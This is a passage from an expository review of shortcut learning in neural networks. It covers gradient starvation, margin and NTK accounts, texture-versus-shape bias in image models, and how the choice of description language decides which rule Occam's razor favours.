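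*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength in a simplified, nearly linear model of a network. It illustrates the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training does not push it to learn chess. According to the paper, learning the arrows is acceptable, and the failure is in not learning chess as well.

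A two-part learner would also stop at the arrows, so in this example starvation and Occam's razor lead to the same choice. The paper suggests that starvation may protect networks from overfitting when the strongest features remain reliable. Starvation departs from the razor only if the first cue is imperfect and memorising removes the remaining errors before the network learns a better cue.

The paper counters starvation by adding a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent on coloured digits whose colours mostly matched the labels in training and mostly contradicted them in the test. The network still learned colour, but with less confidence, and it also learned the digits' shapes. The experimenters had access to the test conditions when they chose the penalty's strength, which a designer normally would not. Puli and colleagues include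 the same penalty among their four losses. They argue that the assumptions behind the starvation proof do not hold in their task, and that the penalty works there because it evens out the margins.

### Are margins the whole cause?

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, test whether controlling margins is enough to prevent shortcut learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are output patterns that the network learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Lim and colleagues study linear networks on data that form clusters, most of which follow the shortcut. They find that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues correspond to the shortcut, so the network learns it first.

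The shortcut also keeps a larger influence after training. For clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, a network that minimises squared error gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

w = πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average scatter within clusters. Take two clusters with m = 1, one holding 90 per cent of the data and the other 10. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster has about five times the influence. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the clusters' sizes hardly matter.

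Lim and colleagues then find that as the output penalty becomes stronger, the ratios between the weights approach those of the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. The network therefore still relies on the shortcut even though its margins can no longer grow, and they conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

The same penalty worked for Puli and colleagues because their stable cue equals the label exactly, so minimising squared error selects it alone. When every cue is noisy, the linear rule with the smallest squared error may have to use the shortcut. The shortcut in the clustered data is therefore partly like the ink marks in the skin photographs, a cue that improves predictions on the training distribution. Lim and colleagues show that shortcut learning does not require large margins, but their result is not a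 second case in which training fails to learn a shorter and more accurate rule.

Three results on linear models seem to conflict because they rest on different losses and standards of comparison. Puli and colleagues found that a linear model relied heavily on the shortcut, as did Lim and colleagues, while Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, which does not depend on a cue's amplitude, because a weight 64 times smaller cancels an amplitude 64 times larger. With cross-entropy and data that the model can fit perfectly, training favors solutions with small weights, and a cue with a large amplitude needs only a small weight. Hermann and colleagues also compare their networks with linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that gives the squared-error solution up to scale when the two classes are equally common. A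 fully trained linear network therefore has almost no bias by their definition, and the same would be true of the linear networks that Lim and colleagues describe.

Hermann and colleagues also trained their ReLU networks with squared error, and those networks did favour the more available cue. Squared error penalises outputs that overshoot the label, so continual pressure to increase margins cannot explain this preference, and availability is a separate cause.

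### Simple by another measure

Those who see shortcut learning as a correct application of Occam's razor can reply that these solutions are simple in a different sense. The max-margin solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, so training that approaches it minimises a kind of complexity, though not program length.

The strongest support for treating small weights as simplicity is the theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. It proves that the smallest possible weight norm for a function of Kolmogorov complexity K grows in proportion to K/log K. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision. Fixed precision gives every nonzero weight a minimum size, so the smallest norm roughly counts the weights a function needs. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the stable cue needs one weight, while the shortcut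 with its memorised exceptions needs up to 299. By this count the stable cue is simpler, although the theorem is about very complex functions. The shortcut has the smaller norm only if the model can use hundreds of near-zero weights. The paper also does not show that training finds the weights with the smallest norm.

The norm also depends on units. Suppose we divide the shortcut by ten, so that its value is +1 or −1. The data still contain the same information, and the length of any rule changes by at most a few bits. But in the example with ten counterexamples, the smallest adequate weights now give the stable cue an influence of about 0.71 and the shortcut 0.41, compared with 0.24 and 1.25 before. Preferring small weights amounts to assuming that large inputs matter more. This may often be sensible, but it is a different assumption from Occam's razor.

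Penalizing large weights can both improve ordinary test results and increase reliance on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove this for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. At the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on the training distribution, strengthening the penalty further makes the model rely more on the shortcut. Tuning the penalty on data from that distribution therefore doesn't minimize reliance on the shortcut.

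The cue a network relies on can also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes two-layer networks trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a small coloured patch in the corner that matched the label. When the experimenters switched the patch's colour at test time, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent scored 66.6 per cent, while those trained with Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, scored 86 per cent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes networks learn different features at more even rates. On digits with one telltale pixel, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit than those trained with Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was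 bright.

Changing the optimiser or the brightness of a pixel doesn't change which rule has the shorter program. Calling all these outcomes simple would require a different measure of simplicity for each optimiser, chosen after seeing what the networks learned.

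## Texture and shape: what image models and people rely on

In the best-known example of a shortcut, networks that recognise objects in ordinary photographs seem to rely on texture, such as fur or elephant skin, while people rely on shape. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of networks favouring simpler features. This example holds only if networks do prefer texture and prefer it because it is simpler, and both claims are in doubt.

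### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The pictures covered 16 kinds of object. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, one for each kind. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled the same pictures. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

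People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, had a bias of 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent, so the architecture does not prevent a network from using shape. They also tested a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignores their arrangement. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. When the patch-based network was trained and tested on the repainted photographs, its score fell to 10.0 per cent.

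Small patches are therefore enough to classify many ImageNet images, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that relying on texture "could be seen as a version of Occam's razor", because a network that can succeed with textures doesn't need to learn much else. But this explains only why a network that starts with texture would stop there, not why it starts with texture. If shape were also enough, the same reasoning would apply to a network that had started with shape.

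### Taking cues away one at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three objections to the cue-conflict test. First, the textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, while the shape took up only part of it. Third, people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

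*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had raised it on the original pictures. A network's score therefore depends partly on how much of the picture each cue fills. Similarly, networks in an earlier experiment relied more on a circle's colour when the circle was larger.

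Burgert and colleagues also argue that a cue can determine the network's answer in a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network hardly needs it for normal photographs. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of names instead of icons.

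| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

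The standard ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture. With a modern training procedure, the same architecture kept 62 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent. EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent, although its training was also up to date. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, matched people most closely.

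The comparison between texture and local shape is less decisive than these figures suggest, because the experimenters removed much more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape in a photograph, while a filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about 52 per cent of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these may disturb a network. Some of the standard network's sharp drop in accuracy may be due to these edges, since a single tile, about 37 pixels wide, can hold a good deal of information. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, a network limited to patches of 33 pixels still had the right class among its five best guesses for 86.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

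People lost less accuracy than the standard ResNet50 whichever cue was missing, including global shape. The suppression test measures how well a viewer recognises objects without a given cue, which depends on how well the viewer can use the others. It does not measure which cue the viewer follows when two conflict. Someone can classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin by its outline and still recognise a cat from shuffled tiles, so Burgert and colleagues have not shown that people lack a preference for shape.

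Evidence also suggests that the original pictures exaggerated the networks' preference for texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in those pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues then made clearer images, each showing a single cue, from classes with a distinctive shape or texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. Kim and colleagues chose the classes for their recognisable cues, so the new score may not hold for all photographs, but a preference that disappears with clearer pictures is weak support for a general rule about networks.

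### How training changes the preference

The training images strongly affect which cue a network uses. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Disrupting shape did the most damage on photographs. The networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others. This makes sense, since a field or a residential area is more a pattern than an outline. Texture isn't a shortcut in aerial and satellite images, because a designer would want the network to use it.

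Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduced the preference for texture in models trained on ImageNet without replacing the photographs. They varied the augmentation, the random alterations that a training program makes to each picture. The usual procedure crops each picture to a random part, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, which often cuts through an object's outline but leaves its texture. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. In another series of experiments, combining colour distortion, blur, noise, larger random crops and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent.

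Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent in that series, while accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent. Part of the loss may come from training on distorted pictures and testing on clean ones. But a loss would also be expected if texture helps to identify ImageNet classes and the network has learned to use it less. Colour distortion alone raised the shape bias to 25.8 per cent without reducing accuracy.

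The networks that favoured texture still detected shape, but their last layers made little use of it. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in cue-conflict pictures from a network's internal signals. It was correct for 77.9 per cent of the pictures with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 66.2 per cent with ResNet-50, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing.

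Many newer models favour shape even on the original cue-conflict pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. When choosing from a list of objects, these models, from 2023 and 2024, had a shape bias of 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. In later tests on the clearer images of Kim and colleagues, every version they tested of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, preferred shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training shifts image networks from texture towards shape.

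Models can also learn to prefer shape without language. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, preferred shape in the tests by Kim and colleagues. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, also prefer shape, although the preference varies a lot between kinds of object.

The wording of a question can also shift the preference. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent by changing only the prompt. Instructions also shifted people's preference, though a separate group that Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape and go by texture still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

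### People who keep to shape

People might prefer shape because they have drawn better conclusions from the evidence than networks have. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this with new objects. Participants learned to sort figures made of coloured patches into five categories. Each category had its own shape and one other cue: the position of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. Participants then sorted new figures in which the two cues disagreed or only one was present, to reveal which cue each person had learned. Each experiment had 25 participants.

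In one version, both cues predicted the category of every training figure. In the other, a fifth of the training figures had no coherent shape, but the second cue still predicted the category of every figure. Someone who knew only the shapes would have to guess on that fifth and would be right about 84 per cent of the time overall, while someone who knew only the second cue would be right every time.

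People still relied on shape when the alternative cue was patch position, segment colour or patch size. On figures with only the alternative cue, they scored between 18 and 24 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which 13 of the 25 participants relied on when colour and shape predicted equally well, and 18 relied on when colour predicted better.

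By contrast, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet favoured the non-shape cue when the two cues were equally predictive, and relied on it almost exclusively when it was more predictive. First training the network on repainted photographs to give it a preference for shape did not prevent this. The network still followed the more predictive cue when the experimenters froze 49 of its 50 layers.

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated that a learner with no initial preference would learn both cues if it applied Bayes' rule to all the evidence, so the training figures don't explain why people ignored one of them. People brought a strong prior to the task, perhaps from a lifetime of seeing objects that are easiest to tell apart by shape.

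This prior seems to include limits on what people can learn, as well as a preference among rules they could learn equally well. In a further experiment, where none of the figures had a meaningful shape, people reached 98.7 per cent accuracy with the colour of the whole figure and 52.4 per cent with patch size. They stayed at chance with segment colour and patch position. Telling new participants which cue to look for, showing each figure for three seconds instead of one and offering a larger bonus did not help. The network learned all four cues.

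For most of the cues, shape was a sensible choice given what people could manage, since 84 per cent accuracy is better than 52 or 20. The clearest sign of a preference that overrides the evidence is that seven people kept using shape even when the colour of the whole figure was always right. Their rule was less accurate than the colour rule and, written as a program, longer, because it has to describe a layout for each category instead of checking one colour. A shape rule may still be short in the terms people use to describe objects.

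### Simpler, more predictive or more available

A network could prefer texture to shape because texture rules are simpler, because texture predicts the labels better, or because texture is more available, meaning easier to extract and use. The evidence favours better prediction as the main explanation on ImageNet, and availability when texture and shape predict the labels equally well. There is little independent evidence that simplicity is the reason.

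On ImageNet, the network limited to 33-pixel patches included the right class in its top five predictions for 86.4 per cent of photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained and tested on repainted photographs, where it had to rely on shape, reached 79.0 per cent. The comparison is rough, because repainting damages shapes as well as textures, but it suggests that local cues alone identify ImageNet classes at least as well as shape alone does. Texture would then resemble the ink marks in the skin photographs, which an accurate predictor should use however long the rule is. The effects of augmentation fit this explanation, since small crops make shape less reliable and noise makes texture less reliable, but they are not conclusive, because blur and noise also make texture harder to extract.

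When cues predict the class equally well, predictivity cannot explain which one a network uses. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks on simple drawings in which both shape and a second cue, either colour or stripes, always indicated the class. Four standard networks ignored shape almost completely and got nearly every drawing wrong when the cues conflicted. Some networks did so partly because they had trouble learning shape. Two vision transformers trained from scratch could not learn the shapes even when there was no other cue. But a small convolutional network learned the shapes almost perfectly when they were the only cue, and still ignored them when colour or stripes were present.

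In one set of drawings, the network could tell the classes apart by whether a rectangle was wide or tall, or by whether its stripes slanted forwards or backwards. Both rules compare two orientations, and neither is obviously shorter.

Jarvers and Neumann trace the preference for colour to how gradient descent averages corrections over many pictures. Corrections that make the network more sensitive to red change much the same weights for every red rectangle, so they add up. Corrections for shape change different weights depending on the rectangle's colour and the background, so they partly cancel out. When they made neighbouring locations inside the network compete, the corrections for different pictures overlapped less. After training on coloured rectangles, that network labelled 86.5 per cent of grey ones correctly, while the ordinary version stayed close to chance. The drawings are far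 simpler than photographs, but the result is good evidence for availability, because the architecture changed while the drawings and both rules stayed the same.

The best evidence that image models favour simple features comes from Fel and colleagues, who extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They counted a feature as simple if a linear formula could recover it from the network's early layers. Colours, lines and blurred backgrounds were simple by this measure, and ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were complex. By the end of training, the simpler features had more influence on the network's answers.

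However, this measures how much work the network does to compute a feature, which is closer to availability than to the length of a rule. The simpler features also had no such advantage after the first pass through the data. During training, the most influential features became recoverable from earlier layers, so the network's reliance on some features may have made them simple by Fel and colleagues' measure, rather than their simplicity causing the reliance.

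An experiment by Hermann and colleagues also suggests that shape is not always harder to learn than texture. They used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Networks were trained to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). Both ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples. By Marty and colleagues' measure, which counts the examples a network needs, AlexNet's rule for shape was therefore shorter than its rule for texture. Small letters are an unusual kind of texture, though, and fur or elephant skin may well be easier to learn.

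## Simple in which description language

Which of two rules is simpler depends on the language used to write them down. The argument that the network chose correctly between colour and shape assumes that colour gives the shorter rule. This is true in a language whose basic operations work on single pixels, because computing a shape takes many more steps than averaging the colour. But a drawing program might store the same picture as a list of objects, with an entry such as "circle, red, 40 wide". The shape rule then reads the first word of the entry and the colour rule reads the second, so the two rules take about the same number of bits.

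Neth notes that predictions from Solomonoff's prior depend on how we encode a real problem as a string of binary digits, and there are many ways to do so. He sets this aside for a more direct problem, which is that even people who agree on how to encode the pictures can disagree about the programming language.

### The invariance theorem

Advocates of Kolmogorov complexity usually answer with the invariance theorem. Take two universal languages A and B, meaning languages that can express any computation. There is a constant c such that

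K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

for every object x. To prove it, we write an interpreter for B in language A, a program that reads and runs B programs. Any B program then works in A if we put the interpreter in front of it, so c need be no larger than the length of the interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where a single constant limits the difference between the two measures of complexity, whatever the object. The theorem does require languages that accept another language's programs unchanged. A language in which one had to write every program out twice would double all the lengths.

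An interpreter for Python may well take many thousands of bits. That hardly matters for a description of a billion bits, but the rules for circles and squares are far shorter. Suppose the colour rule takes 20 bits in the pixel language and the shape rule takes 200, and that the constant is only 200 bits in each direction. Under the theorem, the colour rule could then take up to 220 bits in another language and the shape rule only a handful, so there could be a language in which shape takes 20 bits and colour takes 200. Switching to that language would turn prior odds of 2^180 to 1 in favour of colour into the same odds in favour of shape.

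Because this difference is fixed, a fixed number of counterexamples is enough to overcome it. If each exception takes 12 bits to encode, a learner that uses the pixel language switches to shape after sixteen blue circles, while a learner that uses the other language starts with shape. Without counterexamples, the two learners never agree about blue circles.

Sterkenburg explains why the qualification "up to a constant" matters. If we fix two languages, the difference in complexity per digit approaches zero as sequences get longer. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, which defends Solomonoff's approach, accepts that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation, but treats this as a problem only for short sequences.

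The theorem also limits how much the choice of language affects prediction errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that when a program could generate a sequence, the sequence's complexity bounds the number of wrong predictions from Solomonoff's prior, so changing the language changes this bound only by a constant. But if that constant is a few hundred errors, the circle sorter could misclassify every blue circle the factory ever makes.

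### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman set out this problem in 1955, nine years before Solomonoff's paper, with the emeralds that may be green or grue. The natural reply is that "grue" is artificial because its definition depends on whether someone has already observed the thing. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone has already observed them and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the same extra condition to define "green", as "grue if already observed, and otherwise bleen".

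The objection that nobody would speak such a language doesn't apply to the circles and squares, because "red" and "round" are both ordinary words.

Neth applies the argument to programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter. So after ten zeros, Solomonoff's prior predicts another zero if programs are written in Python, and a one if they are written in the other language.

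Restricting the choice to "natural" languages would solve the problem if we could say which languages are natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers requiring that a language have a short interpreter on some reference machine, or the reverse, but this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Another idea is to average over all languages. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages yield the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, as long as they include every universal machine. Someone still has to decide how much weight each language gets, which amounts to choosing a single language.

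### How a network's design sets its language

A neural network's design gives every function a description length, even without an explicit language such as Python. A code based on how often random weights produce each function gives common functions shorter descriptions, so any design decision that makes a function more common also shortens its description.

Which functions are simple for a network to express depends partly on its activation function. Paren's parity rule is hard for ordinary networks to learn, yet a single neuron can compute it if its activation function is a cosine. If each of the nine digits that matter has a weight of π and every other digit has a weight of 0, the neuron outputs +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd. A ReLU network has to build this alternation from straight pieces, which takes about nine neurons in a single layer. The cosine acts like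 a word for "alternating" that the ReLU network lacks. Even with a cosine, though, training may not find those weights.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured how much such choices matter in untrained networks. They gave the networks random weights, calculated the outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern. They used three measures, which agreed closely: how rapidly the output varies across the inputs (its frequency), the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses with Lempel–Ziv.

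ReLU networks nearly always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply as depth and weight size increased. Adding residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass its activation function, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer width had no effect. The researchers also built a network that weights all frequencies equally. Its random functions look like white noise, and the researchers found the network useless in practice. They conclude that the simplicity bias comes from common components such as ReLU and is not inherent to neural networks.

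The same group trained small networks on images of handwritten digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the strength of the colour indicated the answer. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. Larger constants make untrained networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations more complex. The networks relied on colour when the constant was small, learned the digits best when it was medium, and became worse at the digits when it was large. The images and correct answers were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a network's design helps determine which cue is easier for it to learn.

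In another experiment, an untrained network's language also predicted which feature it would rely on after training. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen in which networks could use either of two equally predictive features of an image. The networks typically relied more on the feature that a linear formula could recover best from their internal signals before training. This measure comes from the same network, but it is taken before the network develops the preference it is meant to explain.

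### Learning an activation function

If design sets the language, one could search for a language that suits a particular task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* does this with activation functions. Teney represents the activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from random weights with the current function, and an outer loop then moves the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. Teney then freezes the function and trains a new network with it in the ordinary way.

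The search improved image classification very little. Starting from ReLU, it found a smooth variant that closely resembles one already in wide use. The gain was larger when the network had to output the class of the same images as a single number. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 42.9 per cent with ReLU to 54.1 per cent with a learned function. Only the encoding of the answer had changed, and that was enough to make the usual description language a poor one. For addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock, the search found wave-shaped functions whose frequency varied with that number. Networks that used them learned one such task about ten times faster.

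Teney also applied the method to collages of digits and photographs like those of Shah and colleagues, but with ten classes instead of two. With ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than chance. Teney then learned one activation function for each half. With the function learned for photographs, a network trained on the same ambiguous collages relied much more on the photograph.

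This result shows that gradient descent does not inevitably favor the digits. However, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, and with long enough training, the network came to rely mainly on the digits again. A prior that made the photograph rule shorter should have kept the network using it. The new function may therefore have changed which cue the network learned first more than which cue it preferred in the end. The networks also had only one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Teney reports that the method steered them slightly better with an extra constraint on weight size, and that the training runs differed less when house numbers replaced the photographs.

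The search also used information missing from the training collages. To learn the function for photographs, the outer loop used held-out collages in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit was random, so they were counterexamples to the digit rule. The designer still had to supply the intention, but did so through the choice of language instead of the training data.

### No single best setting for images

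Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested larger models. They adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models by smoothing the activation functions or rescaling the internal signals, then fine-tuned the models on particular tasks. They measured the bias by comparing how strongly a model responds to broad patterns in an image with how strongly it responds to fine detail.

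A stronger bias helped on ordinary photographs. It raised one convolutional model's average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and two newer sets of similar pictures from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent. On photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, a milder increase worked better, and a vision transformer did best with a weaker bias than it started with. Chang and colleagues also tested the models on images with small changes designed to cause errors. Under one such attack, strengthening the bias reduced the convolutional model's accuracy from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent.

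The study shows that a bias that helps a model in one use can hurt it in another. It does not show which setting would prevent shortcuts, because the gains on photographs are small and none of the tests put two cues in conflict.

Chang and colleagues' measure of simplicity also conflicts with a common account of texture and shape. Fur and elephant skin consist mostly of fine detail, while an animal's outline is a broad pattern. By this measure, a model that relies on outlines should therefore count as simpler than one that relies on texture. Fel and colleagues, by contrast, present the preference for texture as a preference for simpler features. Each ranking is correct in its own description language, and there is no special reason to apply Occam's razor in one language rather than the other.

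### Pretraining as a change of language

Pretraining a network on a large general collection before training it on the task can also change which rules are short. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes a theoretical counterpart. If we put a long record of prior knowledge in front of a short sequence, the combined sequence is long enough that the choice of machine hardly affects the predictions. Rules that reuse patterns from the record then need few extra bits.

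Suppose the circle sorter had already learned to name objects in millions of photographs. The colour rule might still take 20 bits, but the shape rule could fall from 200 bits to 25, because the network would no longer have to build a detector for circles. The odds in favour of colour would fall from 2^180:1 to 32:1, and a single blue circle, which adds 12 bits to the colour rule, would reverse them.

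Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, looked for such a change in language models. They built 20 tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule fit all the training sentences equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then tested the models on new sentences for which the two rules gave different labels. The researchers trained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa from scratch on between a million and a billion words, and compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion.

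Even models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules when no surface rule also fitted the data. But when both rules fitted, they strongly preferred the surface rule. Only the public model chose the grammatical rule with some regularity. The researchers also replaced between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models pretrained on more text generally needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical rule.

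This fits the idea that pretraining gradually makes grammatical rules shorter. It also shows that a word for something must be about as short as its rival, not merely exist. The largest step, from a billion words to 30 billion, is harder to interpret because the public model also learned from other kinds of text, including news and web pages.

The results of Lovering and colleagues fit this too, since their pretrained models needed fewer counterexamples for rules that were easier to learn. These results suggest training a model to parse sentences before it learns the final task. That would be a good test of the description-language explanation, because the experimenter could make the grammatical rule simpler for the model without changing the final training data.

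Later work extends the finding to other kinds of learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models also prefer easily extracted features when they learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tests models given a few ambiguous examples in the prompt. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, tended to interpret the labels as sentiment rather than topic. Its weights did not change while it read the examples, so it must already have had this preference.

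Pretraining can make shortcuts simpler to describe too. *Think Twice* (2023) examined models that answer questions about a text. Larger models with more pretraining generally relied less on shortcuts, with exceptions including two models that relied on the length of the answer. The paper speculates that even more data might lead models to solve easier versions of the task, such as picking out a name of the right kind. A model that has learned to recognise names has a short description for "answer with a name", whether or not its designer wants it to answer that way.

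For the same reason, a designer cannot rely on pretraining to settle the choice between colour and shape. A network that has seen millions of captioned pictures has short descriptions for both "red" and "circle". Pretraining shortens the shape rule more because that rule was longer to begin with, and the two rules may end up about equally long.

### Right prior, wrong language?

One could conclude either that the network's preference for short rules was sound and only its language was wrong for the designer's purpose, or that a prior in the wrong language is simply a wrong prior. Mathematics doesn't distinguish these conclusions, because a language affects what an ideal learner concludes only through the weight it gives each rule, so changing the language is equivalent to changing the prior.

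The first conclusion does have a practical advantage, because it suggests what to change. An engineer who thinks of colour as simple in this language will consider pretraining, a different activation function or a different encoding of the pictures. It also implies that a model will need fewer counterexamples as the intended rule becomes simpler in the model's description language. The experiments with language models support this.

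But if we call a preference for simplicity sound no matter which description language we use to measure simplicity, we rule out almost nothing. Sterkenburg points out that for any prediction method a computer can run, we can choose a universal machine and limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. A network that sorted pictures by the brightness of the bottom left pixel would qualify.

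Sterkenburg also shows that the preference for short programs is less essential to Solomonoff's approach than it appears. Tossing a biased coin to write the random programs yields the same class of priors. If the coin gives a 1 nine times out of ten, the program "1111" has a probability of about 0.66 and the program "00" has a probability of 0.01, although "00" is shorter. For this reason among others, Sterkenburg doubts that the prior Mingard and colleagues found in neural networks stands in for a universal simplicity prior. He regards it as a particular bias that suits one type of compression, and thinks the useful question is which kinds of data it fits.

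The second conclusion is therefore more accurate, provided that "wrong" means wrong for a stated purpose, such as sorting by shape. The correct-application reading still holds conditionally, since colour was the right choice given the pixel language, but it gives no reason to use that language.

Teney argues that researchers arrived at today's activation functions by trial and error, guided largely by results on vision tasks. The intended rule and an equally accurate shortcut get the same score on pictures from the training distribution, so selecting designs by such scores cannot favour the description language the designer needs.

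## Whether the intended rule can be found in the evidence

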